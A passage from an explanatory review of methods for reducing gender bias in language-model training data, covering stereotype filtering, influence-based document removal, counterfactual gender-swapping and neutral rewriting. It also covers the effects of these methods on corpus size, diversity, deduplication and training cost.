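None of these audits tested a filter for gender stereotypes, so their percentages do not apply to one. But a gender bias score based on word associations has the same weakness as a blocklist, because both react to a text's subject regardless of what the text says about it.

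### Whether models need to see harmful text

Even if a filter made no mistakes, a model trained without stereotypes may be worse at recognizing them, which matters if people later use it to moderate comments or check documents for sexism. Exclusion itself depends on this ability. Görge and colleagues use Qwen and Llama models as detectors, and these presumably learned about stereotypes from unfiltered or lightly filtered text.

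The evidence comes from a study of toxic language, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), in which Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, removing toxic text made the models worse at classifying toxicity. Görge and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off, because the filtered models also produced less toxic text, and add that the study didn't examine stereotypes. It is therefore uncertain whether removing gender stereotypes has the same effect, particularly as many stereotypes contain no offensive words from which a model could learn to recognize them.

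A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by training a separate detector on the removed texts and training the model that writes for users on the filtered corpus. A developer can also label harmful texts without deleting them. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the developers of Llama 3 detected toxic content in this way and used the information later in development. Both options work best for models with a single task. A general assistant has to both recognize stereotypes and avoid writing them, so a separate detector solves only part of the problem.

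Exclusion rarely removes every stereotyped sentence. In the table of invented error rates, 1,000 remain at the medium threshold. Those may be enough for a model to recognize a common stereotype, but the model can also still learn it.

### Removing documents by their influence

A developer could avoid many of these losses by finding the few documents that contribute most to a model's bias. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues rank documents by their estimated effect on a bias test:

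Δ(*d*) = *B*(*C*) − *B*(*C* without *d*)

*B*(*C*) is the test result for a word embedding trained on corpus *C*, and *d* is one document. A positive Δ means that removing the document would lower the measured bias. The gender test measures how much closer eight science words are to male words, relative to female ones, than eight arts words are. It expresses the difference in standard deviations.

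The researchers approximate this result instead of retraining the embedding for every document. GloVe learns from a table of how often words occur near each other. Removing a document subtracts its counts from this table, and a formula estimates how the vector of each test word would change:

*w̃*ᵢ ≈ *w*ᵢ − (1/*V*) *H*ᵢ⁻¹ [∇*L*(*X̃*ᵢ) − ∇*L*(*X*ᵢ)]

Here *w*ᵢ is the word's current vector, *X*ᵢ and *X̃*ᵢ are its rows in the table before and after the removal, and *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. ∇*L* is the slope of the training loss and *H*ᵢ is its curvature, which together show roughly where the loss would be lowest after the removal. The calculation is fast because it treats GloVe's other parameters as fixed and covers only the 32 test words.

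The researchers tried the method on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles and 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. To check the estimates, they removed sets of top-ranked documents and trained five new embeddings on each reduced corpus. The predicted and actual results matched closely, with an *r*² of at least 0.985 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

Removing very few articles had large effects. The *New York Times* embeddings started with a bias of 1.14, and removing the 1,000 top-ranked articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the direction of the bias. On Wikipedia, removing ten articles cut the bias by 40%, while removing ten articles chosen by simple counts of which words occur together cut it by only 4%.

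As matched controls, the researchers also removed sets of documents at random. None of the 36 random sets significantly changed the gender result, so the reduction in corpus size does not explain the effect. The ranking also worked for word2vec, another type of embedding. Removing the 10,000 articles that ranked highest for GloVe lowered word2vec's bias from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on word analogies.

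The articles that increased bias most were rarely sexist. Many were obituaries of male scientists, and one listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was one of the articles that reduced bias most. Ranking by influence would therefore keep it, although a stereotype detector might remove parts of it. Ranking by influence discards accurate reports about scientists, but it requires removing far fewer texts.

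The size of the effect depends partly on the test. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their groups. Rare words appear in less text, so a few documents can change their vectors a lot and shift the test average. Brunet and colleagues recognize that someone could exploit this to manipulate the result. Reversing the score by removing 0.07% of the articles therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the corpus is free of gender bias. A second measure, based on a gender direction, also changed as expected after the removal of 10,000 articles, but it used the same science and arts words. A more convincing check would use words that weren't used to choose the documents.

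## Adding gender-swapped copies

Gender swapping puts sentences that nobody wrote into the corpus, whereas exclusion leaves the remaining texts unchanged. Much of the work is making the swapped sentences grammatical and believable. The developer builds a list of word pairs, decides how to handle names, swaps the words and checks the result for errors. The developer then either adds the swapped text to the original (counterfactual augmentation) or replaces the original with it (counterfactual substitution).

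### The word-pair list

Lu and colleagues picked their 124 pairs by hand. Most are obvious, such as he–she, father–mother and actor–actress, but the list also contains bachelor–spinster, governor–matron and manager–manageress. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to the last pair because "manager" has become a neutral word. A program that follows the list turns "She is a manager" into "He is a manageress".

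Görge and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 propose words in 15 runs of 300 words for each gender. They then ranked the words by how often they occur in the corpus, and a human reviewer kept 142 of the 324 most frequent pairs. Each word had to refer to people of one gender only, and it could not be a name or a word only associated with a gender. The reviewer removed "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic. The rule against associations is important because some older lists count "nurse" as a female word. A program using such a list would replace "nurse" itself, but the aim is to make "nurse" appear equally often with both genders.

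In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) started from a single pair, she–he. They trained one model to find other gendered words in Wikipedia and a second to generate a counterpart for each. The resulting list includes himself–herself, which Lu and colleagues had missed, but also beautiful–handsome and jesus–mary. The pair beautiful–handsome works for "the most beautiful girls", but it would also turn "a beautiful garden" into "a handsome garden" unless a later step corrected it.

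### Naive and grammar-aware swaps

Lu and colleagues tested two kinds of swap. The naive swap replaces every listed word with its partner, whatever the context. This causes errors with "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him", but a program with only one partner for "her" will get one of the two wrong. "His" has the same problem, since it should become "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book is his".

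The grammar-aware swap uses part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, to choose between "him" and "his" when replacing "her". It also leaves a gender word unchanged if the word refers to the same person as a proper noun, so that a passage about Queen Elizabeth doesn't become one about a king. This requires knowing which words refer to the same person. Lu and colleagues could use the labels in their coreference corpus, but for ordinary text a developer has to run coreference software, which makes mistakes.

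The researchers tried both swaps on a small language model trained on about 37,000 sentences of Wikipedia text. Before augmentation, the probability of an occupation differed between "he" and "she" by about 5.5% on average. The naive swap cut this gap by 85%, to less than 1%, while the grammar-aware swap cut it by 46%, to about 3%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose by less than 1% with either swap. On coreference resolution, the grammar-aware swap reduced bias by 66% in one system and 68% in another, with almost no change in accuracy.

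The language-model test favors the naive swap, because its sentences ("He is a doctor", "She is a doctor") differ only by that swap and never name anyone. But the veto also has a real drawback, because it preserves the link between gender and occupation in all of Wikipedia's many sentences about named people.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the veto can even strengthen a stereotype. In their example, a text about a man called Tom refers to him as "he" and describes him as a powerful executive. The veto leaves "he" unchanged in the copy, so the augmented corpus contains the association twice. Suppose a corpus has ten sentences about male executives, eight of which name the executive, and none about female executives. After augmentation with the veto, the corpus has 18 sentences about male executives and two about female ones. The male share falls from 100% to 90%, whereas the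 naive swap would reduce it to 50%.

### Pairing names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swap first names as well. The name and the pronoun change together, so the sentence stays consistent and the program doesn't need to know who "he" is. (Zhao and colleagues had replaced names with placeholders, but a model trained that way still meets real names when people use it.)

The names come from US Social Security records. The researchers paired the 2,500 most frequent male names with the 2,500 most frequent female ones, matching them on how strongly they belong to one gender and how common they are. Both criteria are necessary. Men and women are both called Taylor, so if Taylor were paired with John, a man called Taylor would become John and his gender would not change. James is common and Sybil is rare, so if they were paired, most sentences about Sybil would originally have been about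 James, and "Sybil" would take on male associations.

To find the pairs, the researchers plotted each name by how many males and females have it. They then used the Hungarian method, an algorithm that finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Software that recognizes names distinguishes the names Rose and Mark from the words "rose" and "mark".

For substitution, the program decides at random, with equal odds, whether to swap all the listed words and names in a document. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested substitution and several kinds of augmentation on newspaper text and Wikipedia. They measured direct bias with the same type of test as Brunet and colleagues. A score of 0 means no bias, and a positive score means maths or science is closer to the male words.

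| Treatment | News, maths against art | News, science against arts | Wikipedia, maths against art | Wikipedia, science against arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Augmentation, naive | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Augmentation, grammar-aware | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Augmentation, names paired | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Substitution, grammar-aware | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
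| Substitution, names paired | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

On news text, pairing names removed most of the measured bias and made the maths score slightly negative. On Wikipedia, the scores remained large after the same treatment, and some kinds of augmentation slightly raised the science score. The reason for this difference is unclear, but it may be that encyclopedia articles often call people by their surnames, which the name list doesn't cover. The choice between augmentation and substitution made much less difference than the treatment of names.

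The researchers also tested for indirect bias, such as a link between "football" and "business" because both words occur in male contexts. They took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly male or female before treatment and grouped their treated vectors by similarity, without using gender. They then measured how well the groups matched the words' original genders, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

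The untreated embeddings scored almost exactly 1. Substitution with paired names lowered the score to 0.42 on news text and 0.61 on Wikipedia, and no method without name swapping came close. The longer word list alone does not explain the reduction, because when the researchers gave the same names to a method that edits the finished embedding, the score fell by only 11% on news text and 1% on Wikipedia.

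Much of the gender information still remained. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the treated words predicted whether other words had originally leaned male or female with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining information may be harmless, since engineers and cars are related whatever the engineer's gender.

### How the copies go wrong

Many errors come from the word list. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied the name-pairing method to short professional biographies. One woman's Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because the list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "masters" with "mistresses". Part-of-speech tags cannot prevent this, since both senses of "bachelor" are nouns.

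Word pairs missing from the swap list cause other errors. Without himself–herself, a sentence about Laura learning to program became one in which Anthony discovers his passion for programming "after teaching herself some Python". Such gaps also weaken the debiasing, because "herself" keeps all its old associations, and in an augmented corpus the copy repeats them.

A grammatical copy can still be false. Tokpo and Calders give the example of a woman who won the Miss Earth contest in 2011. The word list changes "she" to "he" but has no male equivalent for "Miss", so in the copy a man wins Miss Earth. Their own system changes the title to "Mr Earth", which reads better but is no more accurate. In another biography, the title of the children's book *King Bob's New Clothes* became *Queen Lula's New Clothes*. The researchers warn against using such methods carelessly where facts matter.

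How much these errors matter depends on the model. The winner of a contest is irrelevant to a word embedding used to compare meanings, but people ask chatbots such questions. Augmentation at least keeps the true version in the corpus beside the false one, whereas substitution deletes the true version.

Some sentences have no sensible counterpart. "The lady is pregnant" becomes "The man is pregnant", and words such as "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no counterpart to swap in. Some trans men do become pregnant, but a list with one male and one female column cannot represent trans men as a group, and it leaves out non-binary people. Hall Maudslay and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of every method they compared, since all of them depend on pairs. Even a perfectly balanced corpus can therefore contain hardly any text about non-binary people.

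### Checking the copies before using them

Görge and colleagues measured how often swaps go wrong in the Small Heap corpus. They compared a simple version of the method with one that adds several checks. Both versions replace the original sentence with the changed one, so this is substitution.

The simple version changes each sentence independently with a probability of one half, so a person can be a man in one sentence and a woman in the next. It uses part-of-speech tags to choose the right pronoun.

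The checked version works as follows:

1. It skips any sentence that contains a year from 1000 to 2029 or a word from a list of political and historical terms, such as "president", "war" or "died".
2. It estimates how many sentences must change to give both genders an equal number of words.
3. It replaces words for the overrepresented gender. A language model picks the replacement in 80% of cases, and the program picks one at random in the rest.
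4. A language model compares the new sentence with the original and rejects it if it is ungrammatical or factually wrong.

The table gives the results for gender. "Representation score" here means the Demographic Representation score, which was 0.216 before treatment and would be 0 in a balanced corpus.

| | Simple version | Checked version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences changed | 189,667 (38%) | 80,279 (16%) |
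| Representation score afterwards | 0.121 (44% lower) | 0.080 (63% lower) |
| Decisions judged correct | 40% | 77% |

The checked version changed fewer than half as many sentences as the simple version but reduced the imbalance more. Görge and colleagues credit its targeted choice of sentences, and the word counts support this. Lowering the score to 0.121 takes a net change of only about 78,000 words from male to female, yet the simple version changed 190,000 sentences. Many of its changes must have canceled each other out or not affected the count, even though the researchers describe the method as replacing words for the larger group with words for the smaller one.

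The accuracy figures come from one person's judgment of 100 sentences. Chance could move each figure by 8 to 10 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between them. Leaving a sentence alone also counted as correct if it was unsuitable for swapping, so the figures do not show what share of the changed sentences were good. This scoring helps the more cautious version.

Some false sentences still pass the checks. One comes from a sentence in which a billionaire investor "says he has enough backing" for a plan to split California into six states. Both versions changed "he" to "she". The sentence contains no year, name or listed word, so the checks can't detect that it is about a particular man.

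The keyword list creates another problem because it protects facts about presidents, senators and wars, subjects in which men have long predominated. The filter therefore leaves the association between men and politics in place, and a good representation score for the whole corpus can hide this.

Replacing words in only one direction can also make a sentence ambiguous. One example used to teach the language model what to accept changes "he marveled at her energy" to "she marveled at her energy". The new sentence is grammatical, but "her" could now refer to the woman who is marveling.

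Gender is still the easiest of the three attributes the researchers tested. The simple version made the right decision for only 23% of sentences about age and 6% of those about religion. Pronouns often appear in sentences that have nothing to do with gender, such as one about an engineer reviewing code, but writers seldom mention a person's religion unless it is relevant.

### Copies written by a language model

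A language model can take the whole sentence into account when it swaps genders, but it needs examples of correct swaps to learn from, and few exist. Tokpo and Calders made their own by repairing the output of the name-pairing method. One model found words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy", and a second replaced them with more likely words. A third discarded copies whose gender had not changed. The researchers then trained a text generator on the repaired pairs.

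They compared the generator with the word list on biographies and on online comments, having made both training sets more biased so that any improvement would be easier to see. A classifier trained on the treated text predicts the type of occupation for biographies and toxicity for comments. The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in the classifier's true-positive rate, the share of positive cases it gets right.

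| | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, comments | Gap, biographies | Gap, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 56.6 | 100.8 | 0.105 | 0.940 |
| Word list with paired names | 59.8 | 109.5 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Text generator | 59.7 | 92.8 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

The generator's copies of the comments were more fluent, but the word list reduced the gap between men and women more. On biographies the two methods were almost equal. The word list's awkward sentences therefore did little harm to debiasing in this test. Nobody outside the project rated the copies for quality.

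The generator's copies of comments had lower perplexity than the human originals, probably because the generator also corrected spelling and grammar. Some of its other edits changed the meaning. It turned one nurse's Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing, and "I couldn't read an article" into "I didn't even read an article". Because a generated copy may differ from its original in more than gender, comparing the two is less precise than comparing an original with its word-list copy, where only the swapped words differ.

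Tokpo and Calders's later system, FairFlow, had similar results. On biographies, the version with the automatic word list had a perplexity of 39.9, compared with 43.5 for the ordinary word list, but the gap between men and women was about the same (0.057 and 0.055). The researchers also trained a generator on unrepaired word-list output, and it reproduced the same mistakes. ChatGPT wrote good copies without any training but sometimes skipped names, especially those of public figures. Skipping names makes the swap less complete but may preserve more facts.

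In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) also use a language model to add content. They swap the gender words, then ask Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each sentence with more context. They estimate how uncertain the model they want to debias is about the meaning of each new sentence, and discard the most uncertain 30%. They then train that model further on the remaining sentences.

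The table shows their results for two older models, BERT and GPT-2. The stereotype score is the percentage of test items on which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one, so higher is better.

| | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
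| Untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swapping with added context | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language ability score by 11 points and GPT-2's by almost eight, and adding context recovered most of that loss. The added context improved the bias scores much less, by about one point for each model. On a second bias test, plain swapping was slightly better than swapping with added context for GPT-2 (50.01 against 50.76, where 50 is again ideal), although the researchers write that their method does better on all such measures. For BERT, their method overtook plain swapping only after 75 to 85 passes through the training data.

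The experiment also lacks a control in which Llama rephrases the sentences without a gender swap. The recovered language ability might therefore come simply from training on Llama's fluent prose. A model that has learned stereotypes may also write them into the context it adds.

### Languages with grammatical gender

English marks gender mainly in pronouns and a limited set of nouns. In many other languages, verbs, adjectives and occupation names change too. In Maltese, "He works as a teacher" is "Hu jaħdem bħala għalliem", and "She works as a teacher" is "Hi taħdem bħala għalliema". The pronoun, the verb and the noun all differ. A program that swaps only the pronoun produces an ungrammatical sentence and leaves the masculine form of "teacher" in place.

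In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) augmented Maltese text using a word list translated from English. Some pairs were lost because two English words had the same translation ("gal" and "chick" are both "tfajla"), and others because they had no Maltese equivalent. Swapping words using the final list of 193 pairs changed roughly 71,500 of the 411,000 sentences in the dataset (17.4%).

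In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors. If the sample is representative, the corpus gained about 18,000 faulty sentences. The researchers decided there were too many to correct by hand.

Despite the grammatical errors, augmentation reduced bias in BERTu, a model trained only on Maltese. Its score on CrowS-Pairs, a test on which 50 means no preference for stereotypes, went from 55.40 to 49.19. The multilingual model mBERTu went from 51.20 to 48.83, which is no real improvement because both scores are about equally far from 50. On a second test, which compares sentence embeddings, bias fell by 13 to 14% in both models. These tests don't show whether the models' Maltese became worse.

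Bias is harder to define in languages with grammatical gender. Maltese grammar requires a model to connect "hi" ("she") with "għalliema" ("female teacher"), but a test designed for English could count this as a stereotype. Galea and Borg cite Bartl and colleagues (2020), who found that counterfactual substitution worked in English but was less successful in German. A word list is therefore a weak starting point for these languages. A better program would analyze the grammar of each sentence and change every word that has to agree, as Zmigrod and colleagues proposed in 2019.

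### Rewriting into neutral wording

A developer can also remove gender from a sentence instead of swapping it. The neutral version of Small Heap replaces "he" and "she" with the singular "they". Its representation score is 0.145, about a third lower than the original's 0.216. Görge and colleagues achieved larger reductions with both of their swapping methods.

The comparison is unfair to neutral rewriting, however, because the score depends only on the balance among the gender words that remain. If rewriting removed 90% of both the male and the female words, the score would stay the same, although the corpus would mention gender far less often. The neutral Small Heap had fewer male and female words than before, but male words were still more common.

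In the invented corpus of 200 sentences, neutral rewriting would make every sentence begin "They are a", and "nurse" would complete 3.5% of them. Swapping gives the same percentage after "She is a" and "He is a". But the neutral corpus would not contain "she" or "he", so a model trained on it would learn nothing about what follows them. If the model had already learned a stereotype from other text, the neutral sentences would not directly contradict that stereotype.

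Neutral wording can also make a text harder to follow. "He told her that she had won" becomes "They told them that they had won", so the reader can't tell who won. Unlike swapping, though, neutral wording rarely makes a true sentence false. "They won two competitions in 2011" is still true of the winner of Miss Earth. Neutral wording also suits people who are neither men nor women.

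## Effects on corpus size, variety and gender balance

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about nurses, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he". The table shows what each treatment does to them.

| Treatment | "She" | "He" | Total | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Exclusion of half, whatever the gender | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Removal of 60 "she" sentences | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
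| Augmentation, all copied | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Augmentation, half copied | 90 | 60 | 150 | 60% |
| Substitution with probability one half (on average) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Substitution of every sentence | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Exclusion that ignores the subject's gender removes "she" and "he" sentences at the same rate, so "nurse" becomes rarer with both genders but the female share of "nurse" sentences stays at 80%. If the corpus has 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 about men, "nurse" appears in 8% of the sentences about women and 2% of those about men. Removing half the "nurse" sentences lowers these figures to 4.2% and 1.0%. The difference has almost halved, but "nurse" is still about four times as common with "she". Whether exclusion appears to reduce bias therefore depends on whether the developer measures the difference or the ratio.

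A developer can also balance the sentences through removal alone, but only by using gender to choose which ones to remove. This means dropping 60 of the 80 "she" sentences, which loses most of the corpus's information about female nurses.

### Formulas for the gender balance

Let *p* be the female share and *f* the fraction of sentences copied, chosen without regard to gender. For every original sentence, copying adds *f*(1 − *p*) female sentences and *f* sentences in all:

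female share after augmentation = (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)) / (1 + *f*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5, this gives a female share of 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. Adding the copies multiplies the distance from an even split by (1 − *f*) / (1 + *f*), so copying only a few sentences changes the balance little. For example, if a threshold flags a tenth of the nurse sentences, copying those lowers the female share from 80% to 74.5%.

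For substitution, let *q* be the probability of swapping a sentence:

female share after substitution = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

At *q* = 0.5 the result is 50% for any *p*, so the developer doesn't need to know the original balance. Above 0.5 the imbalance is reversed, and at *q* = 1 the two shares are completely swapped.

The 50% is only an average. If the program randomly swaps each of the 100 sentences independently, the number with "she" has a standard deviation of 5. Hall Maudslay and colleagues randomly swap whole documents instead, so if the sentences came from ten documents, each with ten sentences about one nurse, the standard deviation would be about 16. Such chance imbalances matter little for common words but could be large for an occupation that appears in only a few documents.

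Both formulas assume that the program swaps in both directions. Görge and colleagues describe replacing only words for the gender that the whole corpus mentions more often, which in Small Heap is male. Doing this to the nurse sentences with a probability of one half would turn 10 of the 20 "he" sentences into "she" sentences and raise the female share from 80% to 90%. Representation bias would fall, but the association between nurses and women would grow stronger. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that replacement in one direction reduces stereotypes only for the overrepresented group.

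By the same arithmetic, exclusion can reduce representation bias only slightly. The filter removed 13,452 of the 509,658 Small Heap sentences that mention gender. Even if every gender word in them were male, the Demographic Representation score would fall only from 0.216 to about 0.208. The checked version of substitution reached 0.080. Adding gender-swapped copies of randomly chosen sentences would take about 234,000 extra sentences to reach that score, equal to 46% of the sentences that mention gender.

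### How far the corpus shrinks or grows

SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs. On average, Dolci and colleagues could make gender-swapped copies of only about 60% of the pairs they flagged, because the rest had no gender word to swap. The table applies that average to each of their four thresholds.

| Pairs flagged | Left after exclusion | Copies added | Total after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
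| 3% | 552,900 | 10,300 | 580,300 |
| 5% | 541,500 | 17,100 | 587,100 |
| 7% | 530,100 | 23,900 | 593,900 |
| 10% | 513,000 | 34,200 | 604,200 |

Removing the top 10% shrinks the corpus by 57,000 pairs, while adding gender-swapped copies from the same 10% adds only about 34,000. The augmented corpus is 6% larger than the original, although this method is often associated with doubling the corpus.

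A corpus grows much more without a threshold. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) copied every sentence with a gendered term in the BabyLM corpus, which has about 100 million words of child-directed speech, children's books, subtitles and other text for training small models. The corpus grew by about 59%. The increase depends on the text, the language and the word list. In the Maltese corpus that Galea and Borg augmented, only 17.4% of the sentences changed.

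Each time a developer adds a copy of the whole corpus with another attribute swapped, the corpus doubles in size. Swapping gender and then a second attribute produces four times as much text as the original, and swapping a third produces eight times as much. Substitution can handle several attributes without enlarging the corpus, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues count as an advantage.

### What a copy adds and what a removal takes away

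One SNLI pair consists of "A girl in pink twirls a ribbon" and "A ribbon is being twirled". In the gender-swapped copy, "girl" becomes "boy", and the second sentence stays the same because it has no gender word. The copy adds twelve words to the corpus, but only "boy" differs from the original, and that word is already common in the corpus. The grammar is also the same, and the only new content is a boy in a context where the corpus had a girl.

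A corpus's vocabulary normally grows with its size. Heaps' law describes this growth as *V* = *kN*ᵇ, where *V* is the number of distinct words, *N* is the total number of words, and *k* and *b* depend on the corpus. If *b* is 0.5, a typical value for English, doubling a corpus with new writing adds about 41% more distinct words. Doubling it with gender-swapped copies adds almost none, which is one reason Hall Maudslay and colleagues consider the resulting text unnatural.

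Full augmentation could affect which rare words receive a vector in an embedding. Hall Maudslay and colleagues discarded words that occurred fewer than ten times. A word that occurs five times in the original corpus would occur ten times after full augmentation and receive a vector, although it would still appear in only five contexts.

Exclusion removes the gender word together with everything around it. It can do more damage than the number of lost sentences suggests, because the losses are concentrated in certain subjects. If a developer removed 10% of sentences at random, a word that occurred in only three sentences would have a 0.1% chance of disappearing from the corpus. But if all three sentences are about football, their bias scores may all be above the threshold for removal, in which case the word will disappear. Comparison with a matched control, from which the same number of sentences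 is removed at random, shows how much of the loss comes from the choice of sentences.

Trhlik and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite text, changing the gender or race of people in 84.9% of the corpus's 128-token chunks. They suggest, as a likely explanation for their results, that this brought in more varied words and grammar than plain swapping, but they did not measure the variety.

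### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The n-gram diversity score adds this ratio to the equivalent ratios for sequences of two, three and four words, so its maximum is 4.

Type-token ratio and n-gram diversity both fall as a text gets longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports an n-gram diversity of 2.64 for a sample of news articles but 3.04 for the first three sentences of the same articles. A comparison that ignores length would therefore favor removing texts over adding gender-swapped copies. If Heaps' law holds with *b* = 0.5, removing 10% of a corpus at random raises its type-token ratio by about 5%, even though about 5% of the distinct words are lost.

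The usual remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *SPA* (2026), a study of generated training text, cuts every text to 100 words before measuring diversity. In an augmented corpus, however, small random samples hide the duplication. In a 1% sample, a sampled sentence has only about a 1% chance of appearing alongside its copy. Trhlik and colleagues averaged type-token ratios over chunks of 8,192 tokens. This method could detect swapped copies only if each was near its original.

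The compression ratio, which measures how much smaller a file becomes when a program such as gzip compresses it, also depends on where the copies are placed. Repetitive text compresses better. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends the ratio because it is quick to calculate and agrees with most slower measures. But gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it would miss copies added at the end of a large corpus. Self-repetition avoids this problem by counting how many other texts contain each four-word sequence.

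Neither measure shows which subjects have disappeared. To check topic coverage, a developer can group the texts in the original corpus by their embeddings, then count how many remain in each group after the removal. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) includes grouping by embeddings among its baseline diversity measures. A group that loses 60% of its texts when the corpus loses 10% is worth examining.

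Trhlik and colleagues counted keywords in the BabyLM corpus and found that male terms made up 2.07% of the words and female terms 1.03%. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contains one of these terms would bring both to about 1.95%. Their combined share would rise from 3.1% to 3.9%, because the method copies only sentences that contain them. The corpus would be more balanced, but a larger share of its text would be about people.

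*TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of further training, measures near-duplication as the share of all possible pairs of texts that are nearly identical. In a corpus of a million texts, half of them swapped copies of the other half, every text has a near-duplicate, but this share is almost zero because only one possible pair in a million consists of an original and its copy. The share of texts with at least one near-duplicate, here 100%, is more informative.

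### What deduplication does to swapped copies

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, which can undo augmentation. A common measure of how alike two texts are is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical procedure in which a program cuts each document into overlapping five-character sequences and condenses them into a short signature. The program then compares documents whose signatures partly match, groups those with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, and keeps one document from each group.

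If swapping changes a share *c* of a document's sequences, the similarity between original and copy is (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*). Swapping one word changes five five-word sequences, or about seven five-character sequences if the word has three letters. The table gives rough similarities, assuming that swapped words are spread evenly and that words average six characters, including the space.

| Swapped words per 100 | Five-word sequences | Five-character sequences |
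|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a program that compares five-character sequences would treat all these copies as duplicates. One that compares five-word sequences would keep the copies with three or more swapped words per 100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a higher threshold of 0.95 for comparisons between training samples, which would keep every copy in the five-word column.

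Whether the search finds a pair of duplicates also depends partly on chance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of historical Polish, estimates that its search finds 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 99% of those at 0.9. It keeps the longest document from each group of duplicates. In English, that rule could skew the gender balance by often keeping the female version of a text, because "she", "woman" and "female" are longer than "he", "man" and "male".

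Some deduplication programs compare the meaning of documents instead of their wording. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a model for text about manufacturing, removed documents whose embeddings were very close to another document's. This step and a search for similar wording together removed about 80% of the documents. A gender-swapped copy means nearly the same as its original, so such a program might remove it even if many words had changed.

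The safest order is to deduplicate the corpus, set aside the test data, and then add gender-swapped copies to the training data. Dolci and colleagues shuffled their augmented corpora before choosing the test pairs. In the largest version, about 1,100 of the 10,000 test pairs would have a gender-swapped counterpart in the training data, which could inflate accuracy on that test but not on the outside tasks.

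Near-duplicates also encourage memorization. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) placed artificial 100-token sequences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They then tested how well the model's predictions distinguished these sequences from unseen ones, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. The score was 0.59 for sequences that appeared once, 0.90 for those repeated ten times unchanged, and 0.87 when each repeat had four tokens replaced. Changing a few words therefore does little to prevent memorization, although augmentation normally produces two versions of a text, not ten.

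### The cost in training steps

Each training step processes one batch of texts, so the number of steps is the number of texts divided by the batch size, times the number of passes through the corpus. Dolci and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and up to eight passes, and kept 20,000 pairs out of training. Eight passes take about 69,000 steps on the original SNLI, 62,000 after removing the top 10%, and 73,000 after adding copies of it.

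The difference is larger for BabyLM. Twenty passes through the original corpus take about 140,000 steps and just over 30 hours of processor time, while twenty through the augmented corpus would take about 223,000 steps and nearly 50 hours.

Trhlik and colleagues instead compared all their models over 140,000 training steps, so that a larger corpus did not bring more training. This makes the comparison fair in the amount of computation used, but it changes how often a model trains on each sentence. The steps cover the augmented corpus only 12.6 times, so a sentence without gender words appears about 13 times instead of 20. A sentence with gender words appears about 25 times, half of them in its swapped form.

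As a matched control, they duplicated an equal number of randomly chosen sentences. This control accounts for the larger corpus and the fewer training passes, but not for the higher share of sentences that mention gender. Duplicating those sentences without swapping them would be a closer control.

### Why a bias score cannot judge both methods

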